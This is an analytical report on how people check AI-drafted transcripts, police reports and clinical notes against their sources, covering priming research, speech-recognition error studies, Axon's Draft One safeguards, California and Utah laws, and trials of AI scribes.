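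The suggestion also changed what people heard in other parts of the recording. In the opening 15 seconds, where the detective had heard "pact", only two of the 76 people originally wrote the word "bank". After looking for the Adelaide phrase, 11 of the 30 did. Some said they could hear more now that they knew the conversation was about a bank account.

Asking people to find a phrase implies that it is there, so some may have said they heard it just to be agreeable. The invented phrase also sounded somewhat like the recording, as the 19 unprompted reports of "bank accounts" show. But the same is true of AI drafts, which present their wording as what the speaker said and usually make mistakes that resemble the words they replace.

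### Confidence and accuracy

Experiments with a New Zealand emergency call suggest that how sure people are of what they heard in a recording is a poor guide to whether they heard it correctly, though people checking recordings often rely on it to settle doubts. In 1994 David Bain phoned to report finding his family dead, and a jury convicted him of murdering them. Before his retrial in 2009, a police officer digitising the call thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that the officer was wrong. The court removed the passage from the recording, and the jury acquitted Bain.

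In 2011, Fraser's team played the call to 190 people. None of them heard the phrase at first, but about a third heard it once the researchers suggested it. About half of those stuck with it even after learning that the experts on both sides had rejected it, and they were more likely to judge the caller guilty.

*Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) looked more closely at confidence. Fifty students, most of them taking linguistics courses, heard a 15-second extract under three conditions and could replay it as often as they wished. They first heard it with no information about the disputed passage. Half then received the suggestion "I shot the prick", followed by "I can't breathe", a more plausible reading that may also be wrong. The other half received the two phrases in the opposite order. All the students rated their confidence each time.

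Before the researchers suggested anything, nobody heard the shooting phrase, about a third heard "I can't breathe", and 19 people heard no words at all. When the researchers suggested the shooting phrase, about half of each group accepted it. In the group given this suggestion first, nearly everyone who accepted it expressed confidence, though many had been confident of something else moments earlier. All but one of them changed their minds again when the researchers suggested "I can't breathe". Only one of the 50 students heard "I can't breathe" every time.

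Listeners were asked whether the caller "might have said" the words, and they may have agreed without clearly hearing them. But they knew they were in an experiment on perception and had heard the passage without any prompt, so they were probably more sceptical than an adjuster with a summary to sign. Their confidence mostly followed the latest suggestion. So when an adjuster says they listened and are certain, that is weak evidence if they had already read the draft.

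### The instruction to rely on one's own ears

Australian courts have allowed jurors to read a transcript of an indistinct recording since the High Court's decision in *Butera v DPP* (1987). A detective from the case usually prepares the transcript, and courts treat the detective as an "ad hoc expert" who has gained specialised knowledge by listening many times. The defence can challenge the transcript, and the judge may listen to the recording to decide whether the transcript could mislead. The judge then tells jurors to listen carefully and reach their own conclusion about the words, using the transcript only as an aid. This is known as the aide memoire instruction, and US judges give a similar one.

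The students in Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment did roughly what this instruction requires. They listened carefully, as often as they wished, and reported what they heard, yet about half of them accepted a phrase that the experts had ruled out. The instruction depends on jurors being able to separate what they hear from what they have read. Lawyers and judges need the same ability to screen transcripts beforehand, and nothing suggests that they have it. Fraser notes that the pact transcript passed all of these safeguards. *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (Fraser, Stevenson and Marks, 2011), the 190-person study, concluded that a mere caution from the judge was unlikely to overcome priming.

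Warnings may help briefly. In *Confirmation Bias for Degraded Forensic Audio Evidence*, Giroux (2022) tested Canada's model jury instructions on people who had read incriminating transcripts of innocuous recordings. The instructions reduced incriminating mistakes when people interpreted the recordings straight after reading the transcripts, but made no difference when a week passed in between. A warning at the top of an AI draft might likewise help an adjuster who checks the draft straight away, but not one who checks it a week later.

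Courts sometimes give jurors competing transcripts and let them choose. Fraser and Kinoshita found that 84% of students accepted "I can't breathe" when it was the only phrase they had seen, and 68% accepted it after seeing the shooting phrase. They conclude that a bad transcript can distract people from a better one. With 25 students in each group, the gap is four people and could be due to chance. Still, half of the students who had already accepted the better phrase, "I can't breathe," switched to the shooting phrase.

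### When the recording is clear

The Australian and New Zealand passages were so indistinct that most people could make out little without help. A phone interview is usually much clearer, so listeners have less to fill in from expectation. Giroux compared undegraded recordings with slightly and moderately degraded ones. Across the three levels, people who had read an incriminating transcript misheard the most, followed by people who knew only that the speakers were criminal suspects, and then by people who knew nothing. Clear sound therefore may not remove the effect.

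Automatic transcripts of clear speech also contain many errors that are hard to hear. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, November 2026) examined five-minute samples from 13 young men in the English cities of Bradford and Leicester. Each spoke into his own microphone in a quiet room. The open-source program CrisperWhisper made 1,341 errors, affecting about 10% of the transcripts. In 59% of them, it replaced what the speaker said with something else.

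The researchers judged whether each replacement kept the original meaning, made sense in context and sounded like the real words. In 26.5% of cases, it made sense and sounded similar but changed the meaning. That comes to roughly 210 errors in 65 minutes, or about three a minute, that someone reading quickly or listening casually would miss. Another replacement that made perfect sense on the page changed "I did look at that" to "I didn't look at that". The men had regional accents, which speech-recognition programs often handle badly. The best systems on a public leaderboard now get only about 4.4% of words wrong, but the remaining errors may be just as hard to notice.

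Harrington and colleagues missed several errors themselves in the early rounds of taking turns to correct the program's output into an accurate reference transcript, despite extensive training in phonetics. They also report a pilot study by Harrington and a colleague in which fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the sound was good. They suspect priming. But neither exercise included people who transcribed the same audio without seeing a draft, so haste or inattention could also explain the missed errors, and the researchers call for further tests. The insurer needs to know the cause because careless adjusters need more time or better incentives, but if the cause is priming, more time to listen with the draft beside them may not help much.

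### Written reports and video

Priming also affects how people interpret and remember events they can see. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) used a six-minute video from a police officer's body camera, which showed the officer striking a drunk young man with a baton for no clear reason. The officer had written that the man hit him, and the researchers added a false claim that the man carried a knife. Neither claim matched the video. In a separate check, all 43 people who watched the footage reported that there was no knife.

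Participants saw the report, the footage or both, and about five minutes later answered six multiple-choice questions. For each question, some answers fitted the false report but not the footage. The table gives the average number of false answers, combining groups that received different information about what happened after the incident.

| What people saw | Experiment 1 (408 people) | Experiment 2 (947 people) |
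|---|---|---|
| Report only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Footage only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Report, then footage | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Footage, then report | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Seeing the footage as well as the report reduced false answers by 31% to 45%, but people who saw both gave at least six times as many false answers as those who saw only the footage. People who watched the footage first did slightly worse in both experiments than those who read the report first, though the order made no significant difference in the smaller one.

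Some of the false answers may have been reasonable. One question was why the officer might have been afraid, and a participant could believe that the officer noticed a knife that the camera missed. Participants also answered from memory, and nobody had asked them to look for discrepancies. They were therefore more like an adjuster who reads the summary, plays the call and writes a decision later than one who compares the two line by line.

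In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details, and the researchers asked some of them to look for errors. Even though people had read the accurate summary first, the false details significantly impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

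The researchers tested two safeguards, actively monitoring the report for errors and watching the body-camera footage, and both gave some protection. The journal abstract calls the safeguards "largely effective" at reducing the harm, while the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. Neither abstract ranks the two safeguards. The result for error monitoring is encouraging because this safeguard takes little to put in place. A reader told to find mistakes has a different task from one told to approve a text.

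### Following a wrong suggestion with the image in view

Radiologists have the image in front of them when they decide, so they do not have to rely on memory. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

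| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a detection rate, because it shows how often radiologists overrode a wrong output while looking at the source. Even if the least experienced group checked every image, their review would remove only about a fifth of the errors. But the difference between the columns overstates the harm, since correct suggestions may have helped people who would otherwise have been wrong. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than with systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

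Distrusting AI in particular may not solve the problem. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### Keeping the checker's first impression independent

Having people go to the source before they read the draft isn't a sufficient remedy if they then rely on their impressions. Fraser's listeners first heard the recording without any prompt and still adopted the phrases she suggested later. People who watched the police footage before reading the report did no better than those who read the report first.

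Writing something down before seeing the draft helps more, because the written version stays the same when the listener's perception changes. In Fraser's 2018 experiment, only one of the 76 original transcripts contained "Adelaide bank account". Anyone comparing the transcripts with that suggested phrase would have known the phrase needed investigation, even though every listener in the Adelaide group later thought they could hear it.

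Some police research has used this order with officers' own memories. *Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020) describes an earlier study in which 11 officers wrote statements, reviewed footage from cameras on their eyewear and then amended them. The amended statements were more accurate, though some errors remained. Adams and colleagues found that reviewing footage usually made statements more complete and accurate. But *Truth can be obscured by bodycam footage* (University of Sydney, 2020), a summary of their work, adds that people sometimes left out true details. An organisation that uses this method should therefore keep both the original and amended statements.

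A blind second transcription applies the same idea to an AI transcript. Someone who hasn't seen the draft transcribes the recording, software compares the two texts, and a person investigates the differences. Harrington and colleagues note that manual transcription can take four to ten times as long as the audio, so a 20-minute call would take 80 to 200 minutes. The insurer could hardly do that for every claim. But transcribing only the 15 seconds about the van, which may decide the claim, would take one to two and a half minutes.

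A second speech-recognition program would be much cheaper, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, because such programs tend to output a grammatical, predictable sentence even when the speaker said an odd one. If both wrongly write "I did see the van", comparing the transcripts won't reveal the error.

When the transcripts differ, whoever chooses between them has already read both. Sometimes the safest choice is to mark the passage as unclear. The cold transcripts in Fraser's 2018 experiment varied wildly, apart from the word "money", which 93% of people heard in one section. Their disagreement showed that the recording could not support a confident answer, and a vote among them could not have established what the speaker said.

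An independent checker is useful only if they haven't read the draft. A colleague who reads the adjuster's summary before playing the call starts with the adjuster's expectation. Knowing about the case can have a similar effect, as the story did in Fraser and Stevenson's experiment. Yet a checker who knows nothing about the case will mishear names and technical terms. CrisperWhisper once transcribed "Bradford" as "Brazil", and a person unfamiliar with the city might also struggle. One compromise is to give the checker a list of names and places but withhold the draft and the disputed point until they have written an answer.

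### Finding what the draft leaves out

These methods work best on statements that the draft gets wrong. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the draft leads the reader to look for them. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI missed a cancer, the specialists' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large share of AI errors, but it suggests that people search less effectively where a system has flagged nothing.

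A reader can't find an omission by checking the draft more carefully. Suppose the summary of the adjuster's 20-minute call has eight time-stamped sentences. The adjuster could confirm that all eight are accurate in less than three minutes by listening to 20 seconds of the call for each. But to find the broken traffic light that the summary left out, the adjuster has to go through the rest of the call and check whether each important point appears in the summary. This takes longer when the source is longer, and a shorter summary doesn't make it quicker. A doctor checking a drafted clinical note faces the same problem.

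Reading a full transcript is faster than listening, but the transcript may have gaps. Deletions made up about 37% of the errors Harrington and colleagues counted. In one case CrisperWhisper skipped 11 seconds of speech, around 50 words. The researchers themselves could not understand 69 passages. The program produced words for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without any mark. Software could flag some of these gaps by finding stretches where the recording contains speech but the transcript has no words.

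Before opening the summary, an adjuster could also list the questions the call should answer, such as how fast the driver was going and whether anyone else saw the collision. If the summary doesn't mention a witness, the adjuster knows to search the recording for one. This narrows the search, but it catches only omissions the adjuster thought to ask about, and few adjusters would think to ask about a broken light.

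To catch unexpected omissions, someone who hasn't read the summary has to listen to the whole call and list its main points for comparison. Doing this for 50 calls a month would take about 17 hours of listening. It would correct only those 50 summaries, but the insurer would learn how often its software leaves out something that matters.

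## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police officers now do much the same checking as the insurance adjuster, but with more at stake. In April 2024 Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States, announced Draft One, which transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to draft the report. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 326 police agencies were piloting Draft One within a year.

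The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out in its bill analysis *SB 524* (2025) that prosecutors rely on police reports when they decide whom to charge, and judges rely on them when they decide whom to release before trial. The best-evidence rule doesn't apply to a charging decision, so a false sentence in a report can do harm before anyone has to produce the recording.

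Kulkarni and colleagues, most of whom work at Axon, write that Draft One's compulsory steps are meant to minimize automation bias. Their paper reports officers' ratings, estimates of time saved and a comparison of report quality, but no test of whether the steps make officers check the drafts.

### From recording to signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process in its May 2026 version:

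1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads the audio, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and about five minutes later the officer can request a draft.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words.
3. The software suggests details to add, based on the transcript. The officer can respond to these suggestions and add spoken or typed notes.
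4. The language model writes a draft from the transcript and the notes. The officer either discards it or inserts it into an editor.
5. The officer edits the draft, types their name under a statement vouching for it, and submits it to a supervisor or copies it into the agency's own records system.

The model does not use the video, so it can't report anything that nobody said aloud. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see while recording. In noisy places, they should repeat what people tell them, because the camera picks up its wearer's voice best. They should also translate foreign languages aloud if they can. This advice should produce fuller drafts, but it also makes the officer's account part of the source. If an officer mishears a driver and repeats the mistake, the clearest version of the driver's words on the recording will be wrong.

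Axon doesn't store the officer's notes, and the log records only that the officer supplied some. As a result, no one can later check a sentence that came from the notes against its source. Agencies can also let officers generate a draft from notes alone, with no recording.

By default, Draft One won't write reports on felonies or arrests, though agencies can change this. This limit reduces the harm from unnoticed errors but doesn't make officers more likely to notice them. An officer could get around the limit by entering a different type of incident, but the log would show the change.

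### Passing the checks without playing the audio

Suppose a police officer interviews the driver after the collision, and the transcript drops the same "n't" as in the insurance call, so the draft report states that the driver saw the van.

Where the transcript lacks information the model needs, such as the position of the vehicles, the model leaves a bracketed gap marked INSERT. The officer can't submit the report while any gaps remain. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that filling them gives officers "ample opportunity and incentive" to read and edit the rest of the draft. But the gaps mark information missing from the audio, so playing it would rarely help fill them. The sentence about the van has no gap because the transcript contained the detail the model needed, although that detail was wrong. Officers can also delete a gap without filling it in.

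Agencies can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft, or just warn those who change fewer. An officer with a 400-word draft can meet the 10% requirement by filling two gaps with 20 words each, or by moving a 40-word paragraph, because the software counts moved and deleted words as changes. At 40%, an officer whose 400-word draft was accurate would have to change 160 correct words, and might introduce errors.

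The safeguard most relevant to source checking is access to the recording and its transcript, which officers can choose whether to use. In one version of the software, both appear beside the draft, and in the others the officer opens them by clicking a camera icon. This makes checking easier, but the guide doesn't describe any links from sentences in the draft to moments in the recording, so the officer has to find the relevant moment. In a case described by the Associated Press (2024), Sergeant Matt Gilmore of the Oklahoma City police and his dog searched for suspects for nearly an hour, and Gilmore would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing the report. Playing the whole recording to check an AI draft would have taken longer than writing the report himself.

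Reading the transcript is quicker than playing the recording, but in the collision case the transcript contains the same error as the draft. Some users may only be able to read the transcript, because when an agency creates a new user role, the software by default doesn't let people in that role play recordings. If the agency lets them use Draft One, they can generate and sign a report without being able to hear its source. Agencies can change this setting, and most presumably do so for patrol officers, but Draft One doesn't require them to.

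### Planted errors

Agencies can also have Draft One plant absurd sentences in the draft. Axon's examples include a spy network of trained squirrels and a suspect whose fate depends on a game of rock-paper-scissors. The sentences appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the editor, so even an officer who read the preview carefully has to look through the text again. The software blocks the report until the officer has removed them all.

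Officers can find these sentences by skimming, without knowing anything about the incident. Real errors are occasionally just as obvious. Techdirt describes a draft from Heber City, Utah, which said an officer had turned into a frog because the audio included a film playing in the background. Any reader would have noticed that mistake, but reading alone would not reveal that the driver had denied seeing the van.

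Airports have used a more realistic version of the idea for years. Security officers who screen baggage X-rays almost never see a real bomb, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Threat image projection adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the officer then learns whether they caught it. This raises the share of bags that seem to contain a prohibited item to about 2–4%, according to CASRA (2021), a Swiss research centre for aviation security.

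The system also measures how well each airport screener searches during ordinary work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats, which is a detection rate (d) for planted items. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Draft One's logs, as Axon describes them, record requests for drafts, signatures and changes to settings, but not how many planted errors a police officer missed at first. Every officer who submits a report has removed all the planted errors by then, so the logs don't distinguish careful officers from careless ones.

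Projected threats are useful only if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 security officers to rate 600 of the images, and 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same three researchers had 83 other officers search for the threats. Items at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but items that seemed to pass through solid objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

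The effect was small because airport officers still had to search the bag to find a badly placed gun, but a police officer can find the squirrels without checking the recording. The researchers also worry that airport officers may learn to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons, and police officers could learn to scan for nonsense. Both airport studies measured how well people find planted threats and relied on earlier research for the claim that the system helps them find real ones. The studies therefore support using planted errors more to measure attention than to improve it.

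A closer equivalent for police reports would be for the software to insert a plausible false detail, such as "northbound" in place of "southbound". It could then record whether the officer corrected the detail and restore the original before submission. But the officer may later have to testify from memory, and Spearing and colleagues found that false details in an AI police report impaired readers' memory of the incident. It would be safer to test officers on reports of incidents they did not attend.

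### A signature about memory

Before submitting a report, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail and made any necessary edits. In Axon's default wording, the officer also states that they believe the report to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". The default wording, which agencies can change, does not mention the recording.

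The officer's memory is a useful source because a police report should include what the officer saw and smelled, which an audio recording can't confirm. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, argues in the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that leaving out the officer's own perceptions makes a report worse.

The draft comes from the recording, but the officer certifies it against a memory that reading the draft may have changed. Sergeant Gilmore didn't remember hearing one of the facts in the draft. Such a detail may be accurate, but only the recording can confirm it. An officer who leaves it in because it sounds right has certified something they don't remember and haven't checked.

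An officer can also copy up to half of a draft into another records system, 250 characters at a time, before having to sign it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that Axon had told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

An officer who reviews a draft instead of writing the report may also remember less when testifying. Adams says a sergeant is more likely to remember a report they wrote than one they read. On the same podcast, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, imagines an officer on the witness stand in a homicide trial saying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

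Adams recommends that officers start with their own outline, notes or dictation, let the AI turn that into prose, and then edit every sentence. Draft One lets officers write notes before it generates the draft, which could give them the independent first account that protects against priming. But the software also suggests details from the transcript at this stage, so a transcription error could influence the notes too. Axon then discards the notes, so nobody can later compare what the officer remembered before reading the draft with the report they signed.

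### What happened to the first draft

In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One did not keep the drafts it wrote. Once an officer copied the text into another records system and closed the browser tab, the original was gone. The final report did not show which words came from the software and which from the officer. EFF quoted an Axon product manager telling police that not keeping the drafts was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors.

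In a statement quoted by Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that Draft One mirrored the long-standing police practice of saving only the final, approved report. Another Axon executive compared the drafts with the versions an officer goes through in a word processor. EFF objects that a word-processor draft has one author, while a Draft One report combines an officer's work with that of a company's software. EFF has the better argument, because an officer's correction to the software's text shows that the software made a mistake and that the review caught it, while a change to the officer's own text shows only that the officer changed their mind.

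Some agencies could not identify which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from a period of about four months, but only because it required each one to include a disclosure that staff could search for.

Axon has since added a usage report that covers a whole agency and an option to keep original drafts, according to the 2026 guide. The option is off by default, which Axon says is to avoid storing drafts before agencies have updated their policies. It saves the text from before the officer inserted it into the editor, so the saved draft contains neither the planted errors nor later edits. Agencies can keep these drafts indefinitely or have the software delete them along with the recordings they came from.

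### What California and Utah require

That option responds to laws like California's SB 524. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and associations of police chiefs and officers opposed it. The bill analysis warned that officers might trust AI drafts too much and review them less critically. It also criticized an Oklahoma City detective's claim that "Everything the AI-generated report says was heard", because a language model can combine unrelated remarks or add things that nobody said.

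The law took effect on 1 January 2026 as Penal Code section 13663. Under the text in AGORA, every report written fully or partly with AI must state this prominently and identify each AI program used. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". This verification is a stronger claim than Axon's default statement about recollection, but it doesn't mention the recording either.

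The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines a first draft as the initial document that AI alone produced, and specifies that it is not the officer's statement. A defence lawyer could still use it to show what the software got wrong, but would find it harder to argue that the officer had contradicted it. For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report.

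This section of the law does not require the agency to keep the footage. If an agency's other rules allow it to delete the footage before the audit trail, the trail will point to a recording that no longer exists. An agency that sets its drafts to be deleted along with its recordings could also break the rule on first drafts. Axon's guide warns agencies not to use that setting if they must keep reports for longer than evidence.

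The law covers software that drafts reports from camera footage or rewrites an officer's dictated report. Its wording may not cover a report that a chatbot wrote from an officer's typed notes, even though nobody could check that report against a recording.

Utah passed SB 180 in 2025. According to EFF, the law requires reports made with generative AI to include a disclaimer and officers to certify that they checked them for accuracy. EFF says California's law goes further, partly because keeping the first draft lets judges and defence lawyers see what the officer changed. EFF expected many more states to regulate or ban AI-written reports in 2026.

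### The trial in New Hampshire

Vendors mainly sell these tools on the time they save. In an Axon press release, an officer whose agency was testing Draft One reported an 82% reduction in writing time. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy proposal, notes that most agencies don't have the staff to test such claims. An officer who checks the draft against the recording uses up some of whatever time the draft saves.

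*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. The trial assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, then measured how long each of 755 reports took from opening to submission. The officers with Draft One first watched a 17-minute training video that repeatedly stressed reviewing the drafts thoroughly.

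The researchers found no significant difference in how long reports took. In the main analysis, reports with AI took 30 minutes less on average, but the standard error was 40 minutes because a few reports stayed open for many hours. Without the longest 5%, reports with AI took three minutes more, with a standard error of about three and a half minutes. In an analysis less sensitive to extreme values, the difference was about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. A comparison using 6,084 reports from a full year also found no significant effect.

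That interval rules out a saving close to 82% in the total time per report. It also excludes the 42% that officers estimated in Axon's own paper. Draft One could still have saved time on the narrative, but officers also have to enter details of every person and piece of evidence, and many already used templates for common incidents.

Officers' impressions of whether Draft One saved them time were misleading. Adams says on the podcast that about half of those who used it in the trial believed it had. An agency could be misled in the same way if it relies on officers' impressions to judge whether they check the drafts carefully.

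The trial doesn't show whether officers used the time they saved on writing to check the drafts. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after testing it for three months, and that the deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the time saved. At least some of those officers were apparently reading the drafts carefully, but they may not have been playing the recordings.

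### Whether senior officers notice a difference

In a later experiment, Ian Adams and colleagues asked 92 senior officers to rate 80 reports from a randomized trial. The raters were sergeants or above who had been responsible for approving reports for almost 22 years on average, and they did not know which reports involved AI. According to the ACLU, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80.

The raters saw no overall difference in quality but gave the AI reports significantly lower scores for accuracy (p = .038). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The ACLU quotes Adams's estimate that using AI lowers a report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile for perceived accuracy.

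The result is suggestive but not strong. The researchers tested six aspects of quality, so the probability of getting at least one such result by chance is well above 4%. A common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about .008. All six estimates were lower for AI, but the scores aren't independent because they came from the same people reading the same reports. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than six matching coin tosses, which happen about 3% of the time. The scores also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how many of its statements matched the recording.

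Axon's own study was more favourable, but it didn't measure accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones involved Draft One. The AI reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), with little difference in completeness, neutrality or objectivity. The two studies are compatible, since a well-written report can still be wrong. Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that witness statements drafted by another AI tool in Britain were harder to read than those written by officers, and that some contained invented content.

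The raters in Adams's experiment could not tell AI reports from the others better than chance. They scored the AI reports lower for completeness as well as accuracy, but would have approved about 22% of each kind. A supervisor who reads only the finished report as a second check can't be expected to catch an error like the one about the van.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has decided not to rely on these checks and refuses any police narrative produced with AI assistance. In a memo that EFF quotes, the office says it has "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" but hopes to rely on such reports in the near future.

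### What nobody has measured

No published study has measured how often officers play the recording before signing an AI draft, how many errors the drafts contain relative to the audio, or how many of those errors officers correct. No one has tested whether planted errors, minimum edits or INSERT gaps change any of these numbers.

Agencies that keep both first drafts and footage could now measure the effect of review. Someone who hasn't read the drafts could transcribe the important parts of, say, 200 recordings, and an auditor could compare those transcripts with the first drafts and the final reports. If the first drafts contained 50 errors and officers corrected 20, review removed 40% of them. That 40% corresponds to v × d in the formula for the remaining error rate, but it also includes errors officers corrected from memory.

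To separate v from d, the agency would need to know who played the recordings. EFF found that user logs already record when an officer opens a piece of evidence. The agency could use those logs to count how often officers never open the footage, but an opened file doesn't show that anyone listened. If the software also logged which parts an officer played, an auditor could see whether the officer had played the driver's answer about the van.

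## Clinical notes drafted from recorded consultations

An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, records a consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor reviews and signs. Draft One does roughly the same for police officers. About 30% of US doctors use an AI scribe, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. Digital Rights Watch's *Off the record* cites a report that two in five Australian general practitioners (GPs) do. Police departments normally keep body-camera footage as evidence, but clinics often delete the recording soon after the doctor signs the note, so the doctor's review may be the last chance to check the note against the recording.

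### From the conversation to the record

O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of 57 studies, describe five steps:

1. A microphone records the doctor and the patient.
2. Speech-recognition software produces a transcript and labels the speakers.
3. A language model drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes also using the patient's existing record.
4. The doctor reviews, edits and approves the draft.
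5. The approved note goes into the patient's record.

Suppose the driver in the collision sees a doctor the next day about neck pain and says "I didn't black out." If the transcript drops the "n't", the draft note will record a blackout. Tests have found equally serious mistakes. In one test that O'Kane and colleagues cite, a program transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. Programs also often mistranscribe or omit "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question. Even correctly transcribed words may be attributed to the wrong speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how a doctor's question can be recorded as a symptom the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own.

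Drafting the note with a language model then requires judgment about what to leave out. In one study in the review, 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes contained invented content, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The researchers judged that 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

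### Checking the note against memory

The quickest check is for the doctor to read the draft and see whether it matches what they remember of the consultation. Their memory can include things the recording lacks, such as what they saw while examining the patient and what treatment they intended. They would probably notice if the draft wrongly recorded a blackout, because a real one would have changed the whole consultation. They are less likely to notice if it says the neck pain began the same evening instead of the next morning, although that could matter if the driver claims compensation.

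Clinicians can't realistically play back every recording. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 141 British GPs who used scribes, and most saw at least 26 patients a day. If each consultation lasts ten minutes, playing 26 recordings would take more than four hours. Even ordinary editing could take almost two hours for 26 patients, since clinicians in a simulation that O´Kane and colleagues cite spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

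Notes that doctors write themselves also differ from what was said. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. Some of these were probably sensible omissions, since a good note is shorter than the conversation. A mismatch between an AI note and the recording therefore doesn't show that the doctor would have written a better note.

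### The UC Davis pilot

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes one of the more detailed tests of an AI scribe in ordinary clinics. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health, a university health system in California, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts for four kinds of error and scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if uncorrected).

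| Kind of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination, meaning false information that nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Inaccurate or misattributed information from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that might lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Serious errors appeared in 19 drafts, or 5.3%, and some of those drafts had more than one. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, another included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. The paper's main result is that the other 94.7% were free of significant errors. Both figures describe uncorrected drafts. Nobody rated the signed notes, so the pilot doesn't show how many of these serious errors reached a patient's record.

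The 5.3% is therefore a rough estimate of e for serious errors in the formula for the remaining error rate. With 19 cases among 356 drafts, sampling error alone gives a range of about 3% to 8%. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the organisers requested. The measured rate also depends on the reviewer's instructions, as *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three scribes, found using AI reviewers.

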